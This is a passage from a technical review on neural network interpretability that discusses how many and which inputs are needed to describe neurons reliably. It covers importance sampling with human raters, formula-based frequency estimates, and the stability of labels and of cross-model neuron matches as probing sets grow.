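A label should also pass a test on inputs from a domain that wasn't used to write it. Testing on new inputs from the same corpus isn't enough, because they share its peculiarities. The "song meanings" label for neuron 221 would probably do well on new Quora questions and fail on novels.

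With text, researchers should sample whole documents and keep all of a document's tokens on the same side of any split, so that a label isn't tested on the texts used to write it. Noonan recommends resampling whole groups in the same way to estimate uncertainty. Researchers should also run each document through the model separately. When *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) joined four unrelated texts into one input, some latents stayed active in later texts that were unrelated to those latents.

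The right source depends on what the description is for. Ramaswamy and colleagues advise using data similar to what the network was trained on, which suits a description of what it has learned. A description meant to predict the network's behaviour in use should draw on inputs like those it will receive. Yan and colleagues describe an X-ray neuron that responds to one hospital's markings. Images from a second hospital could show that the neuron's label is wrong, while thousands more from the first might not.

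## The case for choosing inputs deliberately or calculating from the weights

Most inputs, even from a good source, reveal little about a particular neuron, because they neither activate it nor contain the concept in its label. Researchers can save effort by choosing which inputs to examine. For some input distributions, they can also use a neuron's weights to calculate how often it is active, without running any inputs through the network.

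### Judging a label by the strongest inputs

The usual shortcut is to collect the inputs that activate a neuron most strongly and ask people whether the neuron's label fits them. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* illustrates the problem with this shortcut, using a neuron that responds to pets and a probing set of six images: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The neuron is active on the dogs and the cat.

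| Label | Share of activating images that fit | Intersection over union |
|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 |

Raters who see only the three activating images will give "pet" and "animal" the same perfect score. The bear would show that "animal" is too broad, but they never see it, so they are in effect estimating only the label's precision. They also miss the neuron's weaker responses, which can be quite different from its strong ones, as with the latent for Arabic script that Bricken and colleagues studied.

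Some researchers add random inputs to the strongest ones and calculate a correlation over the mixture. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* found that this method also fails its sanity tests. Suppose a neuron is active on 1% of inputs, all of which show animals, while animals appear in 20% of inputs overall. The true correlation between the neuron's activity and "animal" is 0.20. In a sample that is half activating inputs and half random ones, it is 0.82. The correct label would have a correlation of 1 in both cases, so the mixture makes a poor label look almost as good as the right one.

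Another approach, a 2025 method for language models called PRISM, samples texts from a range of high activation percentiles, not just the very top, and groups them by meaning. A language model then describes each group, so a neuron that responds to both academic citations and Korean text can get a separate description for each.

Describing each range of a neuron's activity separately doesn't necessarily give a better description. Clustered compositional explanations, a method for images, divides a neuron's range of values into five bands and writes a logical rule for each. *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) tested the method on neurons in ResNet-50, an image classifier. Activity predicted from the rules had an average correlation of 0.15 with the neurons' real activity, even with up to 15 concepts per neuron. Predictions from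 weighted sums, which used fewer than five concepts per neuron on average, reached 0.38. The comparison isn't entirely fair to the clustered method, because its library of concepts lacks many of the animal species that ResNet-50 has to recognise.

### How importance sampling works

The half-and-half sample would give the right correlation if each input counted less the more the selection favoured it. Importance sampling makes this correction. Let u(x) be the chance of drawing input x from the original distribution and q(x) the chance under the researcher's chosen one. For any quantity h(x), the average over the original distribution is

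E_u[h(x)] = E_q[h(x) · u(x)/q(x)].

An input drawn ten times as often as it should be counts for a tenth as much, so the average stays the same.

Suppose a probing set has 10,000 images, of which 100 show a lizard. A researcher who doesn't know this wants to estimate the share by paying people to label images. An image model flags 200 images as likely lizards, and 90 of them do show one. The other ten lizard images are among the 9,800 it didn't flag. For each draw, the researcher tosses a coin to decide whether to pick a random image from the flagged group or the unflagged group.

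A particular flagged image has a chance of 0.5/200, or 0.0025, of being the one drawn, compared with 0.0001 under uniform sampling, so it counts 0.04 times. An unflagged image has a chance of 0.5/9,800 and counts 1.96 times. The expected estimate is

0.5 × (90/200) × 0.04 + 0.5 × (10/9,800) × 1.96 = 0.009 + 0.001 = 0.01,

which is the true share.

With 100 labels, a uniform sample contains one lizard on average, and its standard error is 1 percentage point, as large as the share being estimated. The weighted sample contains about 23 lizards and has a standard error of 0.47 points. A uniform sample would need about 4.5 times as many labels to reach the same standard error.

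Most of the remaining error comes from the ten lizards that the model missed. They rarely turn up, but each one that does counts 49 times as much as a flagged lizard. If the model's 200 flagged images had included 99 of the 100 lizards, the saving would be about 20-fold, and with all 100 it would be 33-fold.

The variance is smallest when q is proportional to |h(x)|u(x). In the example, this means drawing only lizards, which requires already having the labels. In practice, the researcher has to use an easily computed guess in place of h.

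### A study with human raters

The most thorough use of this idea for neurons is *Beyond Top Activations* (2026), the latest version of the study by Oikarinen and colleagues. Its target is the correlation between a neuron's values a and the labels c, where c is 1 if the concept is present and 0 if not:

ρ = average of [(a − μₐ)/σₐ] × [(c − μ_c)/σ_c],

where μ and σ are means and standard deviations over the probing set. Correlation passed both sanity tests in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, and unlike intersection over union it uses the size of each response.

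For a rare concept, almost all of this average comes from very few inputs. If one image in a thousand has the concept, and a neuron has the value 1 on those images and 0 on the rest, each image with the concept contributes 999 to the average and every other image contributes 0.001. A uniform sample of 180 images has an 84% chance of missing the concept.

The probing set was the 50,000 validation images from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, saw a concept and 15 images and selected the images that contained the concept. Each judgement cost $0.004, so it would cost $600 to have three people judge every image for one neuron and one label.

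The researchers chose the images using SigLIP, a model that scores how well a text matches an image. They drew 80% of the sample in proportion to the size of the product in the formula for ρ, with SigLIP's estimate in place of the human label, and 20% uniformly. The uniform part keeps any image's weight from exceeding five, which limits the error when SigLIP misses a match. The corrected averages are unbiased, but the correlation also divides by an estimated standard deviation, so it has a small bias that shrinks as the sample grows.

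How much this helps depends on how well SigLIP detects a neuron's concept. *Beyond Top Activations* groups the 2,048 neurons in a layer of ResNet-50 by SigLIP's AUROC on their concepts, where 0.5 is chance. The table shows the average relative error in the correlation after 180 images, when raters make no mistakes.

| SigLIP's AUROC | Neurons | Error, uniform sampling | Error, guided sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
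| Below 0.6 | 217 | 27% | 27% |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 209 | 41% | 35% |
| 0.8 to 0.95 | 204 | 45% | 30% |
| 0.95 to 0.99 | 359 | 51% | 21% |
| Above 0.99 | 1,059 | 68% | 9% |

Guidance did almost no harm even where SigLIP's predictions were close to chance, probably because the method also favours images that activate the neuron strongly. Sampling by activation alone did much better than uniform sampling, though not as well as sampling guided by SigLIP.

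Human error is a separate problem. In the latest validation, raters were wrong 23% of the time. If a concept is present in one image in a thousand and raters err at that rate on every image, a single rater labeling a uniform sample would make about 300 false reports of the concept for each true one.

The researchers handle this with Bayes' rule, which combines the ratings with a prior probability that the concept is present. With a prior of 5%, two votes out of three raise the probability to only 15%, whereas a majority vote would record the concept as present. Three votes out of three raise it to 66%. The prior can also come from SigLIP. With a SigLIP estimate of 60%, two votes out of three raise the probability to 83%.

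The reported savings fell between the two versions of the study.

| | First version (2025) | Latest version (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons in the validation with real raters | 5 | 10 |
| Error rate of raters | 13% | 23% |
| Reduction in inputs from guided sampling | about 30-fold | about 13-fold |
| Reduction in ratings from Bayesian aggregation | about 5-fold | about 3-fold |
| Images and raters per image | 90 and 2 | 180 and 3 |
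| Expected error in the correlation, SigLIP prior | about 12% | about 20% |
| Cost of 1,000 neuron–label pairs | $720 | $2,160 |
| Estimated cost without the two methods | $108,000 | about $90,000 |

The later figures are the ones to use because they are based on more neurons and a lower estimate of the raters' reliability. A 40-fold overall reduction still makes a study of this size affordable.

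The main study compared five ways of labeling neurons, using 100 neurons each from ResNet-50 and a vision transformer. Linear explanations, which were fitted to a neuron's whole range of values, had the highest average correlations, 0.18 and 0.25. Two methods that use large language models and focus on strong activations did no better than simpler ones. Oikarinen and colleagues attribute this partly to overly specific labels, which fits the objection to judging neurons by their strongest inputs.

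The size of the lead is less certain because SigLIP helped produce the winning labels and also supplied the prior for scoring them. With a uniform prior, linear explanations scored 0.10 on the vision transformer and the runner-up scored 0.09, a difference well within sampling error.

SigLIP can also replace the raters. On its own, it was about as accurate as 100 ratings combined with a SigLIP prior, or 800 ratings without one. Human ratings alone were the best option only above about 1,000 per neuron and label.

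These savings are only in labels, because choosing the images requires the neuron's value and SigLIP's score on every image. The researchers still ran all 50,000 images through both networks, and SigLIP took about 20 minutes on one graphics processor. Careful sampling also can't find examples that the probing set lacks. A concept present in one image in 100,000 has about a 61% chance of being absent from a random set of 50,000.

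### Inputs made to excite a neuron

When a corpus lacks the right examples, researchers can make them. With images, they can start from noise and repeatedly adjust the pixels to raise the neuron's value. Text is harder because one token can't change gradually into another. Fluent dreaming, a method from 2024, swaps tokens in a prompt to increase the neuron's value. It also keeps the text probable under the language model, because searching only for high values tends to produce gibberish.

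Later systems let a language model design the experiments. MAIA, an automated agent for vision networks, can generate new images or edit existing ones to test an idea about a neuron. The pipeline in *Automating interpretability with agents* does something similar for latents. It collects the examples that activate a latent most strongly, along with some from other activation levels, forms a hypothesis, then writes texts that should activate the latent and texts that shouldn't. This costs between $0.39 and $1.70 per latent.

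The texts that shouldn't activate the latent are particularly useful, because they can show that a label is too narrow. But being able to run experiments doesn't guarantee a good description. MAIA's labels had average correlations of only 0.10 and 0.13 in the study with human raters, and MAIA sometimes gave the label "Undetermined Selectivity".

An image generator can also directly produce as many examples of a rare concept as an estimate needs. Estimating how often one neuron responds to a concept, to within 0.05 with 95% confidence, takes 738 inputs that contain it. If one image in a thousand contains the concept, a random sample would need about 738,000 images to include that many. However, an estimate from generated images applies to generated images, which may lack the backgrounds and oddities of real ones.

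A search for exciting inputs can't show how often a neuron activates. Importance sampling can correct for its choice of inputs because the probability q(x) of each choice is known, but no such probability is available for a prompt that an optimiser has changed hundreds of times. A successful search shows only that the neuron can respond. For the apparently dead neurons that Voita and colleagues found, 20 million tokens could not settle whether they can respond at all, and a successful search would. If the search failed, the question would stay open, because the optimiser may have got stuck.

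A unit's weights can suggest which inputs to try. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues point out in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* that finding activating inputs takes a lot of computation. One of their methods multiplies a unit's outgoing vector by the matrix that the model uses to score possible next tokens, then describes the unit by the highest-scoring tokens, without using any inputs. These descriptions helped the researchers find inputs for some units that had seemed never to activate. However, they describe what a unit does to the output, and a unit that promotes the word "checkmate" may not respond to that word. Combining descriptions of a unit's inputs and outputs worked best.

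### Frequencies from a formula

For one neuron and a normal distribution of inputs, no search or sampling is necessary. Scale the neuron so that its squared weights add up to one, and let the incoming numbers be independent draws from a standard normal distribution. The weighted sum is then also standard normal. With a constant of b, the neuron is active when the sum exceeds −b, which happens with probability

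p = Φ(b),

where Φ(b) is the chance that a standard normal number is below b. A constant of −3.09 gives p = 0.001 at once. Measuring that frequency to 10% by sampling would take about 100,000 inputs.

If the incoming numbers are jointly normal with means μ and covariances Σ, the formula for a neuron with weights w becomes

p = Φ((w·μ + b) / √(wᵀΣw)).

The numerator is the average of the sum, including the constant, and the denominator is the sum's standard deviation. This gives the toy neuron's 33% when both its inputs average 0, and 67% when x₁ averages 1. It also gives the 42% for the neuron with 512 slightly correlated inputs.

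Overlap has a formula too. Take two neurons with constants of zero whose weight vectors are at an angle θ. A standard normal distribution looks the same in every direction, so only the input's direction in the plane of the two weight vectors matters, and every direction is equally likely. Each neuron is active on half of the circle. The two halves overlap over an angle of π − θ and together cover π + θ, so the share of inputs activating both, among those activating at least one, is

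J = (π − θ)/(π + θ).

At 60 degrees, J is 120/240, or 0.5, so the Jaccard distance is also 0.5. At 90 degrees, J is one third, so two such neurons overlap considerably even when their weights are unrelated. With other constants, the overlap has no such simple formula, but a computer can calculate it quickly.

The formula's weak point is its assumption that the weighted sum is normally distributed. Suppose that a neuron's weighted sum is standard normal on most inputs but centres on 10 for the one input in a thousand that concerns chess. With a constant of −5, the neuron is active on almost all the chess inputs and almost nothing else, so p is about one in a thousand. A researcher who correctly measures the mean and variance of the sum and puts them into the formula would estimate p at about one in a million. The formula therefore fails badly on neurons that are both rarely active and meaningful.

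Calculation also becomes harder for many neurons at once, because the inputs that produce a given on/off pattern form an intersection of half-spaces. *Competing with sampling* (2025), a progress report from the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on AI alignment theory, describes an algorithm that matches sampling when the half-spaces are random.

### Calculating through several layers

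In deeper layers, a neuron's inputs aren't normally distributed even if the network's inputs are, because the ReLU function sets negative values to zero. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) track how these inputs differ from a normal distribution. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) is a network in which every neuron receives all the outputs of the layer below.

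Their method summarises the activity in each layer by its cumulants. The first-order cumulants are the means and the second-order ones are the covariances. Those of third and higher order are zero for a normal distribution, so they measure departures from it. The algorithm starts with the cumulants of the input distribution. At each set of weights, it calculates the cumulants of the weighted sums from those of the incoming numbers. At each activation function, it approximates the function by the first terms of a series of polynomials. At the end, it reads off the means.

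For the toy neuron, the simplest step is to calculate an average output from the mean and variance of its sum. The sum has a mean of −1 and a variance of 5, and a ReLU applied to a normally distributed number with that mean and variance has an average output of 0.48. The neuron's average output on the six inputs in its record was 0.75.

The researchers tested the method on random ReLU networks with 256 neurons per layer, using about 17 billion samples per network to establish the true averages. With two hidden layers, their best algorithms were around 1,000 times as efficient as sampling for the same amount of computation. With four, they were 10 to 100 times as efficient. With eight, the algorithms did worse than sampling once they tracked fourth-order cumulants. Sobol sequences, one of the evenly spread designs that Kutomanov considers for probing sets, improved on random sampling by a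 factor of 1 to 10.

Cumulant estimates become more accurate as a network gets wider and less accurate as it gets deeper. Wu and colleagues proved that, for networks of fixed depth with polynomial activation functions, tracking cumulants up to order K gives a squared error that shrinks like 1/n^K as the width n grows. They conjecture that with L hidden layers the error grows no faster than (L/n)^K, but the effect of depth is hard to analyse. In narrow networks, tracking higher orders can make the estimate worse.

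One of their experiments estimates a quantity very close to how often a rarely active neuron fires. They replaced the last ReLU in a network with a threshold, so that the average output was the probability that a neuron's sum exceeded 3. With the same computation as 5,695 samples, the method estimated probabilities of around one in 570,000 with a relative error under 30%. Sampling would need about 6 million inputs to reach that accuracy, and with 5,695 it does worse than guessing zero. The method outperformed every alternative they tried until probabilities fell to nearly one in 57 million.

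These are counts of arithmetic operations. The Alignment Research Center's summary of the work, *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, notes that the algorithms often take longer than sampling in practice because nobody has optimised them for the hardware.

### Why trained networks are harder

Training makes neurons worth describing, but it also makes the approximation less reliable. In a wide random network, departures from a normal distribution are small, and their order of importance is predictable. Training can make a few specific high-order departures matter a great deal, as in the chess example, and an algorithm that tracks only the low orders will miss them. The Alignment Research Center suspects that the algorithm will need extra information, updated throughout training, about which departures to track.

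Some evidence comes from trained networks. Wu and colleagues used their estimates to train a network with eight neurons per layer to imitate a random one with 16. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training. They also cite earlier work that trained small models on handwritten digits using only means and covariances. Neither case is close to a language model, and the method also needs a formula for the input distribution, which we don't have for web text.

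The nonprofit nevertheless conjectures that every network has an explanation, at most about as long as the network itself, that allows an algorithm to calculate as accurately as sampling does in the same computing time. For rare outputs, calculation could require far fewer samples. If an output requires three independent events, each with a probability of one in a million, its probability is 10⁻¹⁸. Observing the output directly would take about 10¹⁸ samples, while estimating the three probabilities separately takes around 3 million.

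The estimate in that example depends on the events being independent. If they always occurred together, the true probability would be one in a million, a trillion times the estimate. The explanation has to capture the structure correctly, and researchers would have to find that explanation, not just know that it exists. It also needn't be readable by people, so it could give accurate frequencies for every neuron without describing any neuron. The Alignment Research Center has since launched a public contest to improve its algorithms, but still only for random networks.

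For trained language models, choosing inputs has so far worked better than extrapolating from a fitted distribution. Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton estimated the probabilities of rare outputs in small transformers, using input distributions they could specify exactly. One group of methods used importance sampling to search for inputs that produce the rare output. Another fitted a distribution to the model's internal values and extended it into the tail. In the talk *Low probability estimation*, Hilton reports that both groups were more accurate than plain sampling, and that importance sampling was the more accurate of the two.

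## What experiments show as the number of inputs grows

Few researchers have recorded the same neurons on larger and larger probing sets to see when the descriptions stop changing. In the experiments that exist, some descriptions settle within tens of thousands of inputs, and others are still changing at the largest number tested. The result depends mostly on what is being measured. An average, such as an activation frequency, keeps changing slightly as inputs are added, but its error shrinks at a predictable rate. A label changes in discrete steps. A measure that depends on a neuron's largest responses can stay steady for a long time and then jump.

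### Scores and labels on real images

Yan and colleagues tested how quickly scores converge on ResNet-50, using the ImageNet validation set, which has 50 photographs from each of 1,000 classes. They chose neurons in the final layer and used the class that training had assigned to each neuron as its concept. They tried five scores that take account of the size of a neuron's responses, including AUROC and correlation. For most of them, the error fell roughly in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of images. At that rate, increasing N from 1,000 to 50,000 cuts the error to about a seventh. A simulation with a concept present on one input in 500 gave the same rate for all five scores.

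On the real images, AUROC did much better than the other scores as the probing set grew. Yan and colleagues suspect this is because final-layer neurons are unusually good at separating their class from the others, which AUROC measures. This is plausible, because estimates of an AUROC near 1 vary little. With ten images of a class, the standard error can be as large as 0.14 for an AUROC of 0.7, but is at most about 0.03 for an AUROC of 0.99. AUROC may not have the same advantage for neurons in earlier layers, which were not trained to match a class.

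These scores all concern a concept the researchers already knew. Finding a label is harder, because the best candidate has to score higher than all the others. Yan and colleagues also ran CLIP-Dissect, an automatic labelling method, on probing sets of four sizes. The method uses CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a text, and chooses the word whose scores best fit the neuron's values. Their paper shows the labels for two neurons in a late layer of ResNet-50.

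| Images | Neuron 2 | Neuron 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | merchandising | python |
| 1,000 | slogan | sculpture |
| 10,000 | signage | reptiles |
| 50,000 | signage | python |

Yan and colleagues conclude that labels become more accurate with more images. Neuron 2 fits this conclusion well. Neuron 20 is less clear, since its label at 50,000 images is the same as at 100, and 100 images can cover at most a tenth of ImageNet's classes. We also can't tell from two hand-picked examples how often labels stop changing. That would require the share of all neurons in the layer that keep their label between 10,000 and 50,000 images.

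The difference between the two neurons probably depends on how far the best label's score exceeds the runner-up's. If the score were accuracy and the list had 1,000 concepts, finding the best label with 95% confidence would take at most 2,120 inputs if it led every other label by 0.1. The number rises to about 212,000 for a lead of 0.01 and to more than 2 million for a lead of 0.003. A label can therefore keep changing long after every score is accurate enough for most purposes. This does little harm when the competing labels are "python" and "reptiles", but the label "sculpture" would mislead a reader.

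### Resampling one probing set

A researcher with only one probing set can still estimate how easily a label might change by using the bootstrap, a standard statistical method. It builds a new set of the same size by drawing inputs from the original with replacement, so some inputs appear several times and about 37% don't appear at all. Yan and colleagues do this 100 times, label the neuron on each new set, and count how often each label is chosen. Instead of reporting a single label, they list plausible labels, starting with the most frequent, until the list accounts for a chosen share of the runs.

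The experiments compared CLIP-Dissect with NetDissect, an older method that checks whether a neuron is active in the parts of an image that people have labeled with a concept. They used ResNet-50, the vision transformer ViT-B/16, and the more recent convolutional network ConvNeXt-Base.

| | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 | ConvNeXt-Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-Dissect: share of runs won by the top label | 66.9% | 51.2% | 53.7% |
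| NetDissect: share of runs won by the top label | 79.2% | 91.3% | 27.8% |
| CLIP-Dissect: labels needed to cover 90% of runs | 3.11 | 5.93 | 5.61 |
| NetDissect: labels needed to cover 90% of runs | 2.08 | 1.34 | 6.99 |

On average, the chance that two resampled sets produce the same label is no higher than the share of sets that produce the most common label. For CLIP-Dissect on the vision transformer, two sets would therefore produce the same label at most about half the time. Yan and colleagues suggest that NetDissect is more stable on ResNet-50 because it uses the location of a neuron's activity within the image. That can't be the whole explanation, because NetDissect is by far the least stable method on ConvNeXt-Base. The number of inputs needed to label a neuron evidently depends on the network and the labelling method as well as on the neuron.

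Resampling can't reveal a bias in the original set of images. Ramaswamy and colleagues labelled a scene-recognition neuron "pool-table" on one image collection and "horse" on another. The neuron might still be labelled "pool-table" in all 100 resamples of the first collection and "horse" in all 100 resamples of the second. A stable label shows only that more images of the same kind would be unlikely to change it.

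Yan and colleagues also prove a lower limit on the chance that the list of labels includes the right one, but their proof treats the 100 runs as independent. Every run draws on the same images, so if those images happen to favour a wrong label, most of the runs will go wrong together. High frequencies in the table are therefore weaker evidence than the theorem implies, though low ones are still a useful warning.

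### Selectivity and heavy tails

Some properties of a neuron take many more inputs to estimate reliably than its label does. One is selectivity, meaning how far a few strong responses stand out from the rest. Neuroscientists had measured it for 674 neurons in the visual cortex of macaques, using 806 images. To test whether 806 images were enough, Dong and Hu (2016), in *Statistics of Visual Responses to Object Stimuli from Primate AIT Neurons*, measured selectivity in VGG, an image classifier whose neurons they could record on as many images as they liked.

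Their main measure was excess kurtosis. If rᵢ is the response to image i and r̄ is the average response, it is

[ (1/N) Σ (rᵢ − r̄)⁴ ] / [ (1/N) Σ (rᵢ − r̄)² ]² − 3.

Excess kurtosis is zero for a normal distribution, and rare, very large responses make it high. Dong and Hu calculated it for the last seven layers of VGG, using random subsets of 100, 1,000, 5,000 and 10,000 ImageNet images and the full validation set of 50,000. In the four convolutional layers, average kurtosis rose with the number of images and levelled off above about 10,000. In the next two layers, it was still rising fast at 50,000. The final layer, which outputs class probabilities, had low kurtosis throughout.

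The rise is slow because kurtosis depends on the fourth power of each response's distance from the mean. Suppose a neuron's responses follow a standard normal distribution, except that one image in 10,000 produces a response of 20. The neuron's true excess kurtosis is about 14.6. A sample of 1,000 images has a 90% chance of missing every such image, and the estimate is then close to zero. If the sample contains exactly one, the estimate is about 80. Almost no sample of this size gives an estimate near the true value, and the average over many samples is about 8, roughly half the true value. Excess kurtosis calculated from N inputs also can never exceed N, so 100 images can't give a neuron a score above 100, however selective it is.

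A curve that has levelled off may rise again for the same reason. If one image in 100,000 gave this neuron a response of 50, the neuron's true kurtosis would be about 69 instead of 14.6. Most random sets of 50,000 images would contain no such image, so the curve would level off well below the true value. The levelling off in VGG's convolutional layers therefore shows that 10,000 images give much the same answer as 50,000, but it doesn't rule out rarer and larger responses.

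Dong and Hu also estimated how many independent dimensions a layer's responses have. They fitted a curve to results from smaller sets of images and neurons and extended it to infinitely many of both. For the last convolutional layer, the 806 images from the macaque study gave a limit of 234 or 284 dimensions, depending on the order of the fitting steps, while the 50,000 ImageNet images gave 1,504 or 1,569. The method was designed to correct for a small sample, but the limit it gave from the 806 images was too low for the larger collection by a factor of five or more. Part of the gap may come from the pictures themselves, since the two collections differ in content as well as size.

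*Understanding Artificial Neural Network's Behavior from Neuron Activation Perspective* (2024) proposes a model in which the number of neurons that have been active at least once also keeps growing with more inputs, though more and more slowly. A small probing set is thus most likely to lack the inputs that matter most, both for measuring selectivity and for checking whether an apparently dead neuron ever activates.

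### Matching neurons across models

Studies that match neurons across language models have used between 5 million and 100 million tokens, though this range may not be a good test of sample size. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) used 100 million, and Nandan and colleagues later adapted its method for their 5 million. The 2024 study measured how far each neuron's best correlation exceeded the baseline and averaged this excess over four other copies of the model. In GPT2-medium, the average exceeded the threshold of 0.5 for 1,253 of 98,304 neurons.

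A much broader study, *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (Dravid, Bahri and colleagues, June 2026), matched neurons between different families of language models, with about 100 million to 30 billion parameters, using about 10 million tokens. Under its simpler rule, neurons in two models match if each is the other's most correlated counterpart, however weak the correlation. The number of matched neurons grew with model size, but more slowly than the total number of neurons.

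| Work | Models | Tokens | Rule | Share matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* | GPT2-medium, five copies | 100 million | Average above 0.5 | 1.3% |
| *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* | GPT2-small, five copies | 100 million | Average above 0.5 | 4.2% |
| *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* | Pythia-160M | 100 million | Average above 0.5 | 1.3% |
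| Nandan and colleagues | GPT-2 Small, five copies | 5 million | Above 0.5 for one pair of copies | 5.7% |
| Dravid and colleagues | Pythia-160M with GPT2-124M | About 10 million | Mutual closest match | 7.2% |

The share of matched neurons depends on the model and the matching rule, so the three shares from 100 million tokens, though the lowest in the table, don't show that small probing sets produce false matches. With the same tokens and rule, GPT2-small has three times the share of GPT2-medium. The rule matters even more. Dravid and colleagues matched 8.6% of neurons between two copies of Pythia-160M trained from different random starting points, nearly seven times the share that passed the 0.5 threshold in the earlier study.

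The closest comparison is between the two results for GPT-2 Small, 4.2% with 100 million tokens and 5.7% with 5 million, but the studies differ in more than the number of tokens. Nandan and colleagues used models three-quarters of the way through training. This probably doesn't explain their higher share, because the share rose during training, from 4.7% at 100,000 steps to 5.7% at 300,000. They also applied the threshold to each pair of copies separately and then averaged the shares, while the older test applies it to a neuron's average score. A neuron that scores 0.7 with two copies and 0.2 with the other two averages 0.45, so it fails the older test but counts in half of the newer comparisons.

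Lowering every neuron's score by about 0.04 would be enough to reduce the share from 5.7% to 4.2%, judging by how quickly it falls between thresholds of 0.5 and 0.6. With 5 million independent tokens, ordinary sampling error in a correlation is far smaller than 0.04, at about 0.0004 for two unrelated neurons. However, neurons that recur across models tend to respond little to most text and occasionally very strongly. A few tokens can dominate their correlations, just as a few images dominate kurtosis, so their sampling error could be much larger.

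Dravid and colleagues varied the number of tokens for one pair of models, matching Pythia-6.9B and OPT-6.7B on sets of 1,000 to 100 million tokens. They compared each set of matches with the one from the next smaller size, and the matches became more stable as the number of tokens grew. They chose 10 million tokens for their main study to balance stability against the amount of computation, which implies that some matches were still changing at that size.

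Matching needs so many tokens because different neurons can look alike on a small sample. If two neurons are both active on the same single token out of 1,000 and no others, their correlation is close to 1, even if they respond differently to other text. Each neuron also has hundreds of thousands of possible partners in the other model, and the true partner must have a higher correlation than all the others, so near-ties cause the same problem as they do for labels.

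For a pair of vision models, the number of matches levelled off by 50,000 images, and the overlap between successive sets approached 1. A vision transformer divides each image into patches, and the correlation uses the neuron's value at every patch. With around 200 patches per image, 50,000 images supply about 10 million values per neuron, similar to the number of tokens in the language experiments. The effective sample size is smaller because patches from one image are related.

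Dravid and colleagues also compared real photographs with generated images, using a different pair of vision models. With 25,000 to 50,000 images, the generated ones produced 93% as many matches as the real ones, and the Jaccard overlap between the two sets of matches (one minus the Jaccard distance) was about 0.8. About 86% of the matches found with real images therefore also appeared with generated ones. They call the effect of the image source modest, which is fair. But once increasing the number of images barely changes which matches are found, adding more of the same kind can't close a gap like this.

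### Choosing a few neurons out of many

Other researchers look for a small group of neurons linked to a particular behaviour. A 2025 study reported "hallucination neurons", whose activity indicates that a language model is making up an answer. Cavus, Sabu and colleagues repeated the search with Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, and tested whether the search finds the same neurons each time (*Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, 2026).

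Researchers had a model answer 2,000 questions from each of three datasets, ten times per question, and kept only the questions it got right every time or wrong every time. They then trained a classifier to tell the two groups apart from the activity of 348,160 neurons, with a penalty that sets nearly all of the classifier's weights to zero. The neurons with non-zero weights, between four and ten for each dataset, are the hallucination neurons.

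Cavus and colleagues repeated the selection on five bootstrap resamples of each dataset. The average Jaccard overlap between the selected sets was 0.47 for general trivia, 0.69 for biomedical questions and 0.45 for questions from web searches. Two sets of ten neurons with an overlap of 0.47 share six or seven neurons. Cavus and colleagues suggest a minimum overlap of 0.7 as a practical guideline rather than a principled limit.

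Correlated neurons explain much of the instability. Of the 22 neurons selected across the three datasets, 19 had a correlation stronger than 0.7 with at least one neuron the classifier left out. When several neurons carry nearly the same information, the penalty tends to keep one and drop the others, and which one it keeps depends on small changes in the data. The classifier's predictions are much less sensitive to that choice. The classifier trained on general trivia reached an AUROC of 0.87 on biomedical questions, even though the two datasets had only four selected neurons in common.

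The experiment uses a fixed number of questions, so it doesn't show how many would be enough. More questions should help distinguish neurons that differ slightly in usefulness. But if two neurons are interchangeable, you can't identify which one is the hallucination neuron however many questions you use, and it would be better to describe the whole correlated group.

### The missing experiment

To find out how many inputs it takes for descriptions to stabilize, researchers would need to record one model on nested probing sets, each containing the one before, from a few thousand inputs to hundreds of millions. On the same recordings, they would track measures such as activation frequencies, Jaccard distances, labels, kurtosis and matches with a second model. Nobody appears to have published such an experiment. Dravid and colleagues come closest, with a range of 1,000 to 100 million tokens,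 but they tracked only matches.

*RACE* (2026) reports a small nested experiment on Qwen3-4B, a language model from Alibaba. It scores neurons on a set of 378 programming problems, selects the top 1% in each layer, and checks how many of the same neurons are selected with fewer problems. In the model's MLP layers, the Jaccard overlap with the full selection was 0.58 with 10 problems, 0.71 with 50 and 0.82 with 100.

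The weakness of this design is that the smaller sets are part of the full set, so the overlap has to reach 1 at 378 problems whether or not 378 are enough. Even if each neuron's score were an average of pure noise, the scores from 100 problems would have a correlation of about 0.51 with those from all 378, because they share data. The overlaps in *RACE* are much too high to be noise alone, but they can't show how well the full selection would agree with one from 378 new problems.

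To measure split-half agreement, researchers divide the inputs at random into two halves, describe the neurons separately on each half, and compare the results. The halves share no inputs, so chance patterns in one shouldn't reappear in the other. *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) uses this method to check how reliably irrelevant text changes a language model's answers to particular questions. On one benchmark, the average correlation between halves was 0.73.

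Each half contains only half the data, so this figure understates the reliability of the whole. The Spearman–Brown formula corrects for that. If r is the correlation between halves, the expected correlation between two full-sized sets is

2r/(1 + r),

which turns 0.73 into 0.84. For sets k times as large as one half, the formula becomes kr/(1 + (k − 1)r). Suppose that activation frequencies measured on two sets of 5,000 inputs have a correlation of 0.5 across neurons. Two sets of 45,000 inputs should then have a correlation of 0.9.

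A nested experiment could test such forecasts at every size. They should work well for activation frequencies, which are averages. They would probably fail for kurtosis, because larger sets include rare responses that were absent from both halves of a small one. Two small halves can even give very similar results because both lack the same rare inputs.

Researchers would have to report results separately for frequently and rarely active neurons, since a high correlation between the two halves across a whole layer may only reflect differences in how often neurons are active. They would also need a second corpus, because two halves of one corpus share its biases. If the two halves agreed much better with each other than with an equally large sample from the second corpus, researchers would learn more by adding new kinds of text than by adding more text from the first corpus.

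## What more inputs cost, and when they stop improving a signature

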